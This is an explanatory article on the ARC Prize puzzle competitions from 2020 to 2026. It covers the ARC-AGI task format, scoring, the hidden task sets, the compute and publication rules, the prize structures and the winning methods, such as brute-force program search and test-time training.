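# The ARC Prize competitions and what their compute-limited results show

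## What are the ARC Prize competitions, and what must an entry do?

The ARC Prize is a yearly competition in which computer programs try to solve abstract visual puzzles that neither the programs nor their developers have seen. It has run since 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An entry runs on limited hardware without internet access, and a team that wants prize money must publish its code. The organizers set a target of solving 85% of the hidden puzzles. Nobody reached it in 2024 or 2025. Four teams passed it in 2026, and the best entry, submitted by Yi-Chia Chen under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

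AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Chollet uses the term for a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems its makers did not design or train it for. This is why every puzzle in the benchmark follows its own rule. If contestants could practise for the test, a high score might reflect only the practice.

### What a task looks like

The organizers call each puzzle a task. A task consists of a few demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. Each demonstration pair is an input grid and an output grid, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and then produce the output for each test input. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the report on the first ARC Prize, grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell holds one of ten values, and the median number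 of demonstration pairs is three. People see the values as colours, while programs receive them as the digits 0 to 9.

The task below is an invented one, much smaller than most real ones. Zeros are empty cells.

```
Pair 1               Pair 2               Pair 3
input    output      input    output      input   output
0 3 0 0  0 0 0 0     2 0 0 0  0 0 0 0     0 7 0   0 0 0
0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0  0 0 0 0     0 0 0   0 7 0
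0 0 0 6  0 0 0 0     4 0 0 0  2 0 0 0     0 5 0   0 5 0
0 0 0 0  0 3 0 6     0 0 1 0  4 0 1 0     0 0 0   0 0 0
```

In the first pair, both coloured cells end up in the bottom row. "Move everything to the bottom row" would explain that, but it fails on the second pair, where the 2 stops on top of the 4. So the cells fall and pile up. The third pair adds a complication: the 5 hangs in mid-air without moving, and the 7 comes to rest on it. The simplest rule that fits all three pairs is that 5s are fixed shelves and every other coloured cell falls until something stops it. Here is the test input, with the answer beside it:

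```
Test input   Answer
8 0 0 2      0 0 0 0
0 0 3 0      8 0 0 0
5 0 0 0      5 0 0 2
0 0 3 5      0 0 3 5
0 1 0 0      0 1 3 0
```

The 8 drops one row onto a shelf and the 2 drops two rows onto another. The 3s pile up on the floor, where the 1 already is. The three pairs do not prove any of this, because no 8 appears in them and a contrived rule could treat 8s differently. A solver has to prefer the simple rule. People do this without noticing, but a program must have the preference built in or learn it.

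Many tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version of the benchmark, have simple rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the harder 2025 version, gives "objects fall down" as a typical example. The newer tasks combine rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes, and fit each shape into the matching hole. In another, the solver must place shapes in sequence because each position depends on the previous one. In others, the rule varies with some feature of the surroundings, or the solver must infer the meaning of symbols in the grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the organizers launched in March 2026, replaces static grids with interactive games that have no stated rules.

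### Scoring

Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, an entry submits exactly two output grids for every test input. It gets the point if either grid matches the correct one exactly, and nothing otherwise. A single wrong cell makes a grid incorrect, even in a 30-by-30 grid with 900 cells. The entry must also get the size of the output grid right, which can differ from the size of the input.

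The second attempt helps when the demonstrations are ambiguous. In the example above, a solver unsure whether the 5s are fixed might submit one grid where they stay in place and another where they fall.

Some tasks have more than one test input. Of the candidate tasks that the organizers tried out on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one test input and 29% had two. A contest score therefore need not equal a whole number of tasks. Chen's 91.25% equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks in the private set, which would fit a program that got one of two test inputs right on some task.

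### Why people find the tasks easy

The tasks assume what psychologists call Core Knowledge: objects that persist and can touch or support one another, small-number counting, symmetry, and inside versus outside. Children have these concepts before about the age of four. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. The falling-cells task is easy for a person because a person already knows what falling is and only needs to notice that it applies.

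Two people took the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. Researchers at New York University gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten succeeded. These results are weak evidence of how an average person would do, since the first comes from only two testers and the second counts a task as solved if any of the ten workers solved it.

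Chollet and colleagues measured human performance more carefully for ARC-AGI-2. They tested 407 people in a conference room over 515 sessions, paying them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each task they solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at test inputs and succeeded in 62% of them, with successful attempts taking a median of 2.2 minutes. Viewing a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the failures include people who looked briefly at a task and moved on. The researchers found no statistically significant link between success and occupation, programming skill or mathematical background.

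The evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are "easy for humans" in the sense that, as the organizers report, at least two ordinary people solved each one. This is partly because the organizers removed tasks that fewer than two people solved. On the remaining tasks, participants got 66% of the attempted test inputs right. The 85% target is well above what a typical participant achieved, and closer to the performance of a good solver or a small group pooling their answers.

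### The public, semi-private and private sets

The organizers publish some of the tasks and keep two other sets secret, one more strictly than the other. Testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to its owner's servers, after which they could leak, so the organizers use one secret set for commercial models and the other only for offline programs.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
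|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Learning the format and training systems |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Testing one's own system |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models; in ARC-AGI-2 also the live contest leaderboard |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Final contest scores |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, but the published data set contains 1,000, which matches the count by the research group Epoch AI. The difference does not affect scores, because contest results come only from the hidden tasks.

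The semi-private set dates from the middle of 2024. Until then, ARC-AGI-1 had one hidden set of 100 tasks. The organizers used that set for both the running leaderboard and the final ranking in every contest from 2020 to 2024, which gradually revealed information about its contents to contestants. With ARC-AGI-2, a team sees its score on the semi-private tasks during the contest, and its score on the private tasks determines its final ranking.

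The evaluation sets are more closely matched in ARC-AGI-2 than in ARC-AGI-1. In ARC-AGI-1 the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, so a team could score well on the public tasks and then lower on Kaggle. For ARC-AGI-2 the organizers used the human results to divide the tasks into three evaluation sets, and average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. A large gap between a system's public and private scores on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore a sign that its makers have tuned it to the public tasks. The organizers also removed the tasks that programs in the 2020 contest had solved, mostly by brute-force search through many candidate programs.

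### Induction and transduction

Two approaches, induction and transduction, recur in nearly every contest entry. Induction means finding a program that reproduces the demonstration pairs, then running it on the test input. Transduction means predicting the output grid without first writing a program.

On the falling-cells task, an inductive system might produce a short program that works upward from the bottom row and moves every cell other than a 5 down until the space beneath it is occupied. It can run this program on the three demonstration inputs, and if any cell differs from the known outputs, it discards the program and tries another. A transductive system, typically a neural network, would write out the twenty digits of the answer one after another. It has no program to check against the pairs, so its designers need another way to tell good answers from bad ones, but it can handle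 rules that are easy to recognize and awkward to put into code. Some teams also train the network further on the demonstration pairs of the task it is solving, which is called test-time training.

### The organizers and the contests

Chollet ran the first contest on Kaggle in 2020 to test his hunch that existing methods would do badly on the benchmark. In 2022 and 2023, he and Lab42, a Swiss non-profit AI laboratory, ran two more contests called ARCathon. He and Mike Knoop created the ARC Prize in 2024 with a small, self-funded team, and in 2025 the ARC Prize became a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet and Knoop sit on its board as co-founders, and Greg Kamradt is its president.

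For the 2026 competition, ARC Prize listed three goals: to get more AI researchers working on new ideas, to make progress towards AGI open source, and to speed up the discovery of AGI. The foundation holds that AGI will take more than scaling up existing models, and that it requires systems that can adapt to new situations as efficiently as people do. Chollet and colleagues also argue that open research needs funding because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing most of their work. The founders bet on their theory of AGI by choosing tasks that they expected the dominant methods to fail. In their report on the 2024 contest, they took four years of low scores as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled.

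The table lists every contest so far. ARC Prize's published history has no team count for 2020 and no winning score for 2022. It lists the two joint winners of 2023 at 30%, while Chollet and colleagues report that one of them, MindsAI, had reached 33% by the end of that contest. MindsAI also had the highest score in 2024 but kept its code private, so the first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%.

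Scores on different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Scores dropped from 2024 to 2025 because the tasks were harder. The program that won in 2024 scored 56% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from games and uses a different scale.

| Year | Contest | Benchmark | Teams | Best score on the private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
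| 2020 | Kaggle contest | ARC-AGI-1 | – | 20% |
| 2022 | ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | 118 | – |
| 2023 | ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | over 265 | 30% or 33% |
| 2024 | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 55.5% (prize winner: 53.5%) |
| 2025 | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 with ARC-AGI-3 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 with ARC-AGI-2 | 72.56% |

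## What did the contests before the ARC Prize, from 2020 to 2023, achieve?

Between 2020 and 2023, three contests raised the best score on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks from about 20% to 33%. Programs that searched through hand-written grid operations account for most of that gain. The last few points came from a neural network trained further on each task it had to solve, an approach that became important in later contests.

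### The 2020 contest

Chollet's first contest, the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, ran on Kaggle for three months in the spring of 2020. The prize pool was $20,000 (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, 2024), and 914 teams took part (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). Entries had three guesses at each test input, one more than an ARC Prize entry gets.

Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* reports that participants tried decision trees, genetic algorithms, vision models and cellular automata, among other methods. None worked without hand-coded background knowledge about the tasks. The organizers report that no entry using deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, scored above 1%. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, solved none of the public evaluation tasks when researchers simply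 prompted it for answers. A conventional network needs many examples of one problem, whereas an ARC task supplies about three examples of a problem that appears nowhere else. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the number of possible output grids at 10⁹⁰⁰, of which one earns credit.

Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as icecuber, won with a score of 20.6%. The second and third teams each solved 19 of the 100 hidden tasks, according to *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a list that ARC enthusiasts maintain. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) reports that the second-place team preprocessed the grids and then searched in much the same way as Wind. Scores fell quickly below the top three. One participant solved 7% of the tasks by training a small decision tree on each task to predict where to crop the grid. Another solved 3% by using an evolutionary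 method to generate candidate programs, according to *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021).

### How icecuber's program worked

Wind solved ARC tasks by hand and wrote 42 functions based on what the solutions required. Each function turns one grid into another, for example by cropping it, filling the inside of a shape or changing a colour. Some have several versions, such as the function that erases a colour, which has one for each of the ten colours. Counting all versions, there are 142 operations.

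Given a new task, the program applies the operations to every grid in it at once, the test input as well as the demonstration inputs. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call each resulting set of transformed grids a piece. The program then applies the operations to the pieces, and repeats this until it has built chains of up to four operations. The number of possible chains grows by a factor of 142 with every step:

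| Operations in the chain | Possible chains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 142 |
| 2 | 20,164 |
| 3 | 2,863,288 |
| 4 | 406,586,896 |
| 5 | 57,735,339,232 |

A fifth step would have meant nearly 58 billion chains. Programs of this kind often stop at three or four steps because the number of chains grows so quickly, according to *MADIL* (2025). Doubling the operations from 142 to 284 would also have multiplied the number of four-step chains by 16, to about 6.5 billion.

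Wind kept the search manageable partly by discarding duplicates. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the program does not build on the result again. It stored at most about ten million pieces, while there were about 409 million possible chains of up to four operations.

The program then checks each piece against the demonstration pairs. If a piece contains the correct output for every demonstration input, the chain that produced it is a candidate rule. The program already has that rule's answer to the test input, since it transformed the test input along with the demonstration inputs.

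Several chains often pass this check. If the rule is to erase the grey cells and mirror what remains, "erase grey, then mirror" and "mirror, then erase grey" both pass, and they always give the same answer. "Erase grey, mirror, then fill closed shapes" also passes if the demonstrations contain no closed shapes, but it gives a wrong answer if the test input has one. The program therefore ranks the candidates by complexity and submits the three simplest.

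For tasks where no chain fits, Wind added a fallback that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call the greedy stacker. It looks for the piece that best reproduces part of the demonstration outputs, then for another that reproduces cells still missing, and lays the pieces over one another, treating empty cells as transparent. For example, if the correct output is the original grid with a border around one shape, one piece can supply the grid and another the border. Searching all such combinations would be infeasible, because ten million pieces form about fifty trillion pairs.

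Wind's program works by induction, as described in the previous section, and uses no machine learning. Its knowledge is what Wind learned from solving tasks and wrote down as operations. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) argues that a longer list of operations may raise the score but makes the system less intelligent by Chollet's measure, because more of the skill was built in from the start. The same paper notes that these programs most easily solve the tasks people find hardest, such as rotations and logical combinations of two grids. A search program and a person who both scored 20% would therefore be showing rather different abilities.

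After winning, Wind wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." A member of the second-place team thought that none of the 914 teams had found a satisfying AI-based solution.

### What all the entries solved together

Teams wrote different lists of operations, so their programs solved different tasks. ARC Prize later found that the 2020 teams had together solved 49% of the private tasks, counting a task if at least one team solved it. This was more than twice Wind's score, and all of the solutions used some form of brute-force search.

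The count of 49 out of 100 tasks includes every task for which at least one team had the right grid among its guesses, and only someone who already knows the answers can tell which team that was. A real combination of the programs must choose three guesses from many conflicting proposals and run all its parts within the time limit. The best one made from the 2020 programs reached 29%, according to *Lab42* (2023), an article in the Swiss local newspaper Davoser Zeitung. It therefore missed roughly 20 of the 49 tasks that some team had solved. The 49% also means that nearly half of the hidden tasks could be solved by brute force, which affects how far later scores on the same set can be trusted.

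### The ARCathons

Nobody held a contest in 2021. In May 2022, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Lab42 (2022) announced its opening and invited people to enter a new ARC competition, which became the ARCathon. The Mindfire Foundation runs the laboratory, and Pascal Kaufmann founded it. Lab42 promised to display the names of the most successful participants in stone in the Swiss Alps. There were also cash prizes, but the amounts are less certain. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee count over $100,000 in prizes across three international competitions, which would leave about $80,000 for the two ARCathons.

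Teams from 47 countries entered the 2022 contest. Michael Hodel, a student at ETH Zurich, won, ahead of a software company from Davos and a Danish app developer. Hodel used brute-force search, as Wind had. A Vanderbilt University team that tied for fourth place also used it, with a program that searched for solutions in a language of visual operations. Lab42 and Hodel then raised the record above 30%, again by combining existing programs.

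After the contest, Hodel made a more lasting contribution, a domain-specific language for ARC, which is a small programming language containing only operations useful for these puzzles. Hodel wrote solutions in it for all 400 public training tasks, so the language can express a very wide range of rules. Yet *Awesome ARC* lists the solver in the same code collection as solving only 6 of the 100 hidden tasks. Unlike a person who has understood a puzzle and can write down its rule, a program has to find the rule among all those the language allows, and a richer language allows more of them.

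The 2023 contest drew teams from 65 countries, and two very different entries tied for first place. One came from Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia, who competed as Team SM. Kazeminia's published program from that year combines several solvers, and *Awesome ARC* lists it as solving 31 of the hidden tasks. The other entry, from Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, was a neural network.

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes the approach, an early version of which competed in 2023. Cole and Osman started from LongT5, a language model that Google had built for long texts, and wrote each task out as a line of digits. The model then predicted the output grid directly, a method called transduction. They also tried having the model write code, but that did worse. The training material included language and programming exercises and large numbers of synthetic tasks.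 They generated some of these tasks by sampling operations from sets modelled partly on those Wind had written for a search.

At the contest, the model first trained briefly on altered copies of the demonstration pairs, an early form of the test-time training that the 2024 winners also used. Cole and Osman measured the effect on the private set with a later version, which ran for two hours on a single graphics processor. The trained model scored 5% on its own, 13% when it answered rotated and flipped copies of each task and the most frequent answer was used, and 39% when it also trained on the task first.

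*Awesome ARC* gives MindsAI's record in early 2024 as 34%, against the 33% that the organizers report for the end of 2023.

### Had progress towards general intelligence stalled?

The top score rose by 13 points in four years, while AI laboratories built ever larger language models. The organizers blamed the slow rise on a lack of progress towards AGI. In their view, the larger models had gained many specific skills but very little ability to work out something new.

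The benchmark went unsolved in these contests, but that is weak evidence about what the field could do, because it is doubtful that enough capable people were trying. The 2020 contest drew a respectable 914 teams, but they competed for a small sum, and the two ARCathons together drew fewer than half as many. Few researchers knew about the benchmark, which ARC Prize itself has called "fairly obscure".

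The hardware limits are another possible explanation, since the largest language models could not enter an offline contest, but the evidence on this point favours the organizers. Researchers outside the contests had no such limits, yet in one test that Cole and Osman cite, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solved 10.6% of the public tasks, which are easier than the hidden ones. These bigger models, with more computing power, still did worse than Wind's 2020 program. However, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee roughly doubled the accuracy of language models by changing how they presented the puzzles, so some of the early failures came from crude prompting.

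The 2024 contest, with a prize pool of over a million dollars, partly tested the explanation that progress had been slow because the prizes were small. As the contest entered its sixth week, MindsAI, which Hodel had by then joined, raised the record to 41%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3*. The record had risen seven or eight points in a few months, after rising 13 in four years. The newsletter also reports that only six teams had so far beaten the open-source programs that anyone could download and submit. The early gain therefore went to a team that already had a working method, and the larger prize had not yet led many others to one. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the prize and how much from MindsAI having more time.

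A larger problem is that ARC scores don't reliably measure progress towards general intelligence. Wind's program raised the record from zero to 20%, yet neither Wind nor the organizers considered that a step towards AGI. If a score can rise that far without such progress, a flat score doesn't reliably show a lack of it. The contests do support a narrower claim about method, that networks whose weights stayed fixed while they answered new puzzles did badly, even as the networks grew larger. The approach that eventually did better was already in use by a very small team in 2023, during the supposed stall.

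## What do the rules demand, and why?

A team that enters the ARC Prize submits a complete program, including the weights of any model it uses, and Kaggle runs the program on a standard machine with a time limit. The organizers have changed the machine, the publication rule and the prizes since 2024, but they have kept the target for the static puzzles at 85%.

### Time and money per task

Teams submit a notebook, a file of code that runs from top to bottom. According to ARC Prize's guide to the 2026 contest on interactive games, Kaggle first runs the notebook to check that the code finishes without errors. If the team then submits it, Kaggle runs it again on the hidden games and reports a score. Each submission counts toward a daily limit.

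In 2024 the machine had a single P100, a graphics processor made by NVIDIA, and Chollet and colleagues valued a run at about $10. In 2025 ARC Prize moved to four L4 processors, a newer NVIDIA model, and valued a run at about $50. Two entrants' papers, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) and *ARCANA* (2026), report that the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 kept the same machine and the same 12 hours. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, an entry gets nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000, a much larger processor with 96 GB of memory, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026). It must play 110 hidden games in that time, according to *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026). The last two columns of the table divide each year's limits by the number of tasks.

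| Contest | Machine | Time limit | Hidden tasks in one run | Time per task | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | one P100 | 12 hours | 100 | 432 seconds | $0.10 |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | four L4s | 12 hours | 240 | 180 seconds | $0.21 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | four L4s | 12 hours | 240 | 180 seconds | $0.21 at the 2025 value |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | one RTX PRO 6000 | 9 hours | 110 games | 295 seconds | – |

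The dollar values are rough. ARC Prize said the 2025 machine had twice the compute of the 2024 one, but its dollar values for the two differ by a factor of five. A run also had 2.4 times as many tasks in 2025. If compute only doubled, each task got about a sixth less than in 2024, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were harder.

After the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the winning entry cost $0.20 per task. This is probably a ceiling that applied to every entry and not a measurement of the winner's program, because ARC Prize lists the same cost for all five prize-winning teams. One run covers 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, and the full $50 budget divided by those 240 tasks is $0.21, close to the reported figure.

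The 2025 rules also require an efficiency of about $2.50 per task for the grand prize. This does not fit the stated $50 value of a run, because 240 tasks at that rate would come to $600, twelve times as much. ARC Prize does not explain the figure, but someone may have taken $50 as the price of one hour and multiplied it by the run's twelve hours.

The time limit restricts how much a language model can write. Nguyen and Trinh calculated this limit for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. The 240 tasks contain about 340 test inputs. On the four L4s, the model produces about 490 tokens (word fragments or symbols) per second, or about 21 million over twelve hours. This comes to about 62,000 tokens per input, enough for one long attempt at each but not two, although the rules allow two answers. Nguyen and Trinh therefore had the model write a short Python program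 after its first answer and used the program's output as the second. When the model ran out of tokens and had to answer anyway, it was rarely right.

Memory is the other constraint. The four L4s have 24 GB each, which must hold both the model and its working notes on every task it handles in parallel. The strongest model that Nguyen and Trinh used has 125 billion parameters but activates only 6 billion for each token, so it is fast but takes up a lot of memory. Each of its layers has 512 specialized parts, called experts. Removing a quarter of them raised the room for working notes from 0.55 million to 1.39 million tokens, which let the model work on more tasks at once. The larger processor in the ARC-AGI-3 contest helps with memory but less with speed. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle*, a template for entrants, runs a 120-billion-parameter model on it and warns that the model is too slow to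 consult on every decision.

### Why entries run offline and under a cap

Running entries offline protects the hidden tasks. An entry cannot send them to a commercial model or back to its own developers, who could then tailor their next entry to them. But it also means no closed model can compete, because its owner would have to hand over the weights.

The cap on compute exists because many methods improve if they run for longer. A program that searches for rules will find more of them with more time, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute it used. Chollet and colleagues concluded from the 2024 contest that a score should now be attributed to an approach together with its compute budget. For example, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task and kept those that fitted the demonstration pairs. Chollet and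 colleagues estimated that this method would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it tried about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. That is at least $20,000 per task, against $0.10 under the contest's cap. Nobody has run this experiment, and the estimate assumes that success keeps rising with the number of programs.

The cap does not exclude brute-force methods that need little compute. Agnis Liukis, competing in 2024 as alijs, reached 40% on the private set by searching through hand-written operations, the same kind of method Wind's 2020 program used.

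A cap also makes the contest affordable to run. If all 15,154 entries in 2025 had each used the full twelve hours, the computing would have been worth about $758,000, more than that year's grand prize.

### Publication and the case of MindsAI

To be eligible for a prize, a team must release all the code and methods it wrote itself under a licence that lets anyone reuse them without conditions, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Code from other people can carry a stricter licence as long as it allows public sharing. The purpose is to let each year's teams start from the best methods of the year before.

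In 2024, teams could see their scores before deciding whether to publish. MindsAI had the top score but chose not to publish, so first prize went to a team called the ARChitects. MindsAI gave up little money, because its score of 55.5% was too low for the $600,000 grand prize and the prizes for top scores totaled only $50,000 across all the winning teams. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that sums of this size would not persuade venture-funded startups or large companies to share their work, and planned changes for 2025.

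The main change is that, since 2025, teams have had to publish their solutions before learning their scores on the private set, so they can no longer weigh a known result against the value of keeping their method secret. Their semi-private scores still give them a good idea of what to expect. In 2026 ARC Prize applied the same condition to all three tracks and added that it would remove prize-eligible teams from the ARC-AGI-2 contest if they did not publish. MindsAI competed again in 2025 and this time released its work, which earned it third place and $5,000.

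Some evidence suggests that publication has the intended effect. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025, followed the design that the ARChitects had published the year before. Nguyen and Trinh then started one line of their 2026 work from NVARC's released model and raised its average score on the semi-private tasks from about 29% to 33%. Ideas also spread without publication. Chollet and colleagues report that MindsAI's unpublished use of test-time training inspired many teams to invent their own versions, though those teams had to redo the work.

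In 2026 the organizers also tried to get teams to publish earlier. The ARC-AGI-3 contest offered two milestone prizes for the best open-source entries so far, one at the end of June and one at the end of September, and ARC Prize gave $37,500 for the first. A team that won a milestone prize revealed its method to rivals months before the contest ended. Tufa Labs, a private AI laboratory, won the first milestone with an entry named The Duck and still went on to win the contest.

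### What the prizes reward

In 2024 and 2025 most of the prize money depended on scoring 85%. The first team to reach that score in 2024 would have received $600,000, and in 2025 up to five teams that reached it would have shared $700,000. Nobody won the money in either year, and it rolled over both times. The 2025 budget also included $75,000 for papers, $175,000 for prizes to be announced later, and $50,000 for the top five scores. NVARC received $25,000 for its top score of 24.03%, the ARChitects $10,000 for second place, and the next three teams $5,000 each.

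This arrangement tied almost all the money to an event that might never happen, and a team with a good but incomplete method had little to gain. The 2026 contest spread the money more widely, with $2 million in total across ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and papers, including $700,000 for ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize published two versions of how it would divide that $700,000. In the earlier one, ARC Prize explained that ARC-AGI-2 was appearing in an official Kaggle contest for the last time and that the grand prize would therefore go to the top score, whatever it was. First place was worth $425,000, subject to publication, an interview and a condition on the type of solution, and a further $200,000 was reserved for a score of at least 85%. The final version separated the grand prize from the score:

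| Prize in the final 2026 rules for ARC-AGI-2 | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress prizes | $275,000 | The eight highest scores, from $75,000 for first place to $15,000 for eighth |
| Grand prize | $275,000 | The best write-up of a solution, judged on six equally weighted criteria |
| Bonus prize | $150,000 | A score of at least 85% on the private set |

Under this rule a team could win the grand prize without having the highest score. The organizers had used a similar six-part scale for the 2025 paper awards, and its criteria included accuracy, novelty and how well a paper explained why its method worked. If the 2026 criteria were similar, the score counted for about a sixth of the total.

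Yi-Chia Chen had the top score and also received the grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal reports that Chen won roughly $450,000 across the score and paper tracks, and that the four teams above 85% shared the $150,000 bonus. The size of that bonus confirms that the later rules applied. Under them, Chen would have received $75,000 for first place, $275,000 for the write-up and, if the four teams split the bonus equally, $37,500 from it. These add up to $387,500, and most or all of the rest presumably came from the paper awards.

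Under the final rules, the bonus was to go to the first eligible solution above 85%, but the organizers divided it among all four. The private scores come out together after the contest, so it would have been hard to say who was first. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Altogether the organizers paid out nearly $1 million of the $2 million on offer.

### Objections to the limits

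The most obvious objection is that the limits exclude the strongest models, so the contest cannot show what AI as a whole can do. The organizers' answer is a separate leaderboard outside the prize competition, opened in 2024 as ARC-AGI-Pub, where entries could use the internet and commercial models. An entry could spend up to $10,000 on access to those models, 1,000 times the $10 of compute in a Kaggle run. That allowed $100 per task on the 100 semi-private tasks alone, or $20 per task if the entry also ran on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

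The organizers tested these entries on both the semi-private and public tasks, and treated a gap of more than ten points between the scores as a sign that a system had been fitted to one set. ARC Prize paid the model fees when it checked a high score. The leaderboard no longer has the $10,000 limit, and in September 2026 the organizers published a $26,000 test of a frontier system, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's cost per task against its score because ARC Prize considers efficient problem solving part of intelligence.

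In 2024, Chollet and colleagues also gave a more ambitious answer, that beating ARC-AGI might not require massive compute, because the best scores on the capped and uncapped boards were within two points of each other. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the boards used different sets of tasks, which the organizers suspected were not equally hard, and the Kaggle teams had spent months building systems for this kind of puzzle. Still, the 2026 result supports the broader claim, since four teams passed 85% on a harder benchmark for about $0.21 per task.

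A second objection is that this price leaves out everything a team does before the run. NVIDIA presented NVARC's 2025 win as a breakthrough in economical reasoning, but NVARC had already trained its model on 3.26 million puzzle examples. Another 2025 entry came with more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026). Teams also test many versions. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the hidden tasks, which at $50 each would cost up to $9,450, close to the 2024 limit on the uncapped board.

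The organizers justify ignoring this cost on the grounds that the benchmark is designed to make preparation useless. But Chollet and colleagues also observe that successful test-time training relies heavily on earlier training with extra ARC-like data, so preparation does help. The benefit has limits. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 additional synthetic tasks for NVARC's model and found that they did not improve on what 1,920 real tasks had achieved. A cap on preparation would be hard to enforce in any case, because the organizers control only the machine used for the final run. The $0.20 is best read as the cost of using a finished system, which excludes the cost of developing it.

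A third complaint is that Kaggle's hardware changes, so a higher score might only reflect a better machine. That hardly matters between 2024 and 2025, because the benchmark changed too. From 2025 to 2026, the benchmark, the processors and the time limit for ARC-AGI-2 stayed the same, so more hardware doesn't explain the rise from 24.03% to 91.25%. The rise came from better open models, better methods and more efficient use of the same four processors.

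## How did the 2024 winners reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1?

The winning team of 2024, the ARChitects, trained a language model on ARC-like puzzles before the contest, then trained it again during the contest run on the demonstration pairs of the hidden tasks. The model generated several candidate grids for each test input and ranked them to select the two to submit. This method is transduction, because the model produced the grids directly instead of writing a program to produce them. The team members were Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, and David Hartmann of Lambda, a company that rents out computing power.

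ARC Prize received 17,789 entries in 2024. These were the top scores:

| Prize | Team | Private set | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | MindsAI (unpublished) | 55.5% | – |
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

Both scores above 50% came from systems that trained during the run. The next team finished 13.5 points behind the ARChitects.

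### Test-time training

The weights of a language model, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed after its developers finish training it, even when it reads a new task's demonstration pairs in its prompt. In test-time training, the program trains the model on the new task, produces an answer, and then usually discards the changes. The rules allow this because each hidden task includes complete demonstration pairs and lacks only the output for the test input.

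The program turns the pairs into practice questions with known answers. For example, the falling-cells task in the first section has three pairs. The program sets aside any one of them, gives the model the other two along with the input of the third, and has it predict the third output. A training step then adjusts the weights to make the correct output more probable.

Suppose the program sets aside the third pair, the only one that contains a 5. The other two pairs don't show that the 5 is a fixed shelf, so the model will probably let it fall. The training step then corrects this error, which puts the information missing from the prompt into the model's weights.

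Three questions are too few to train on, so the program also makes altered copies of the whole task. It can rotate and reflect the grids in eight ways, swap the colours, and change the order of the pairs. If it turns the falling-cells task on its side, the cells slide sideways in every pair, and the puzzle still has one consistent rule. If it recolours the grids, the shelves might be 2s or 8s, so the model can't rely on memorizing that 5s stay put. Even with the background colour fixed, a task with three pairs has about 17 million such copies (8 orientations, 6 orders and 362,880 recolourings). The program trains on a few dozen to a few hundred of them.

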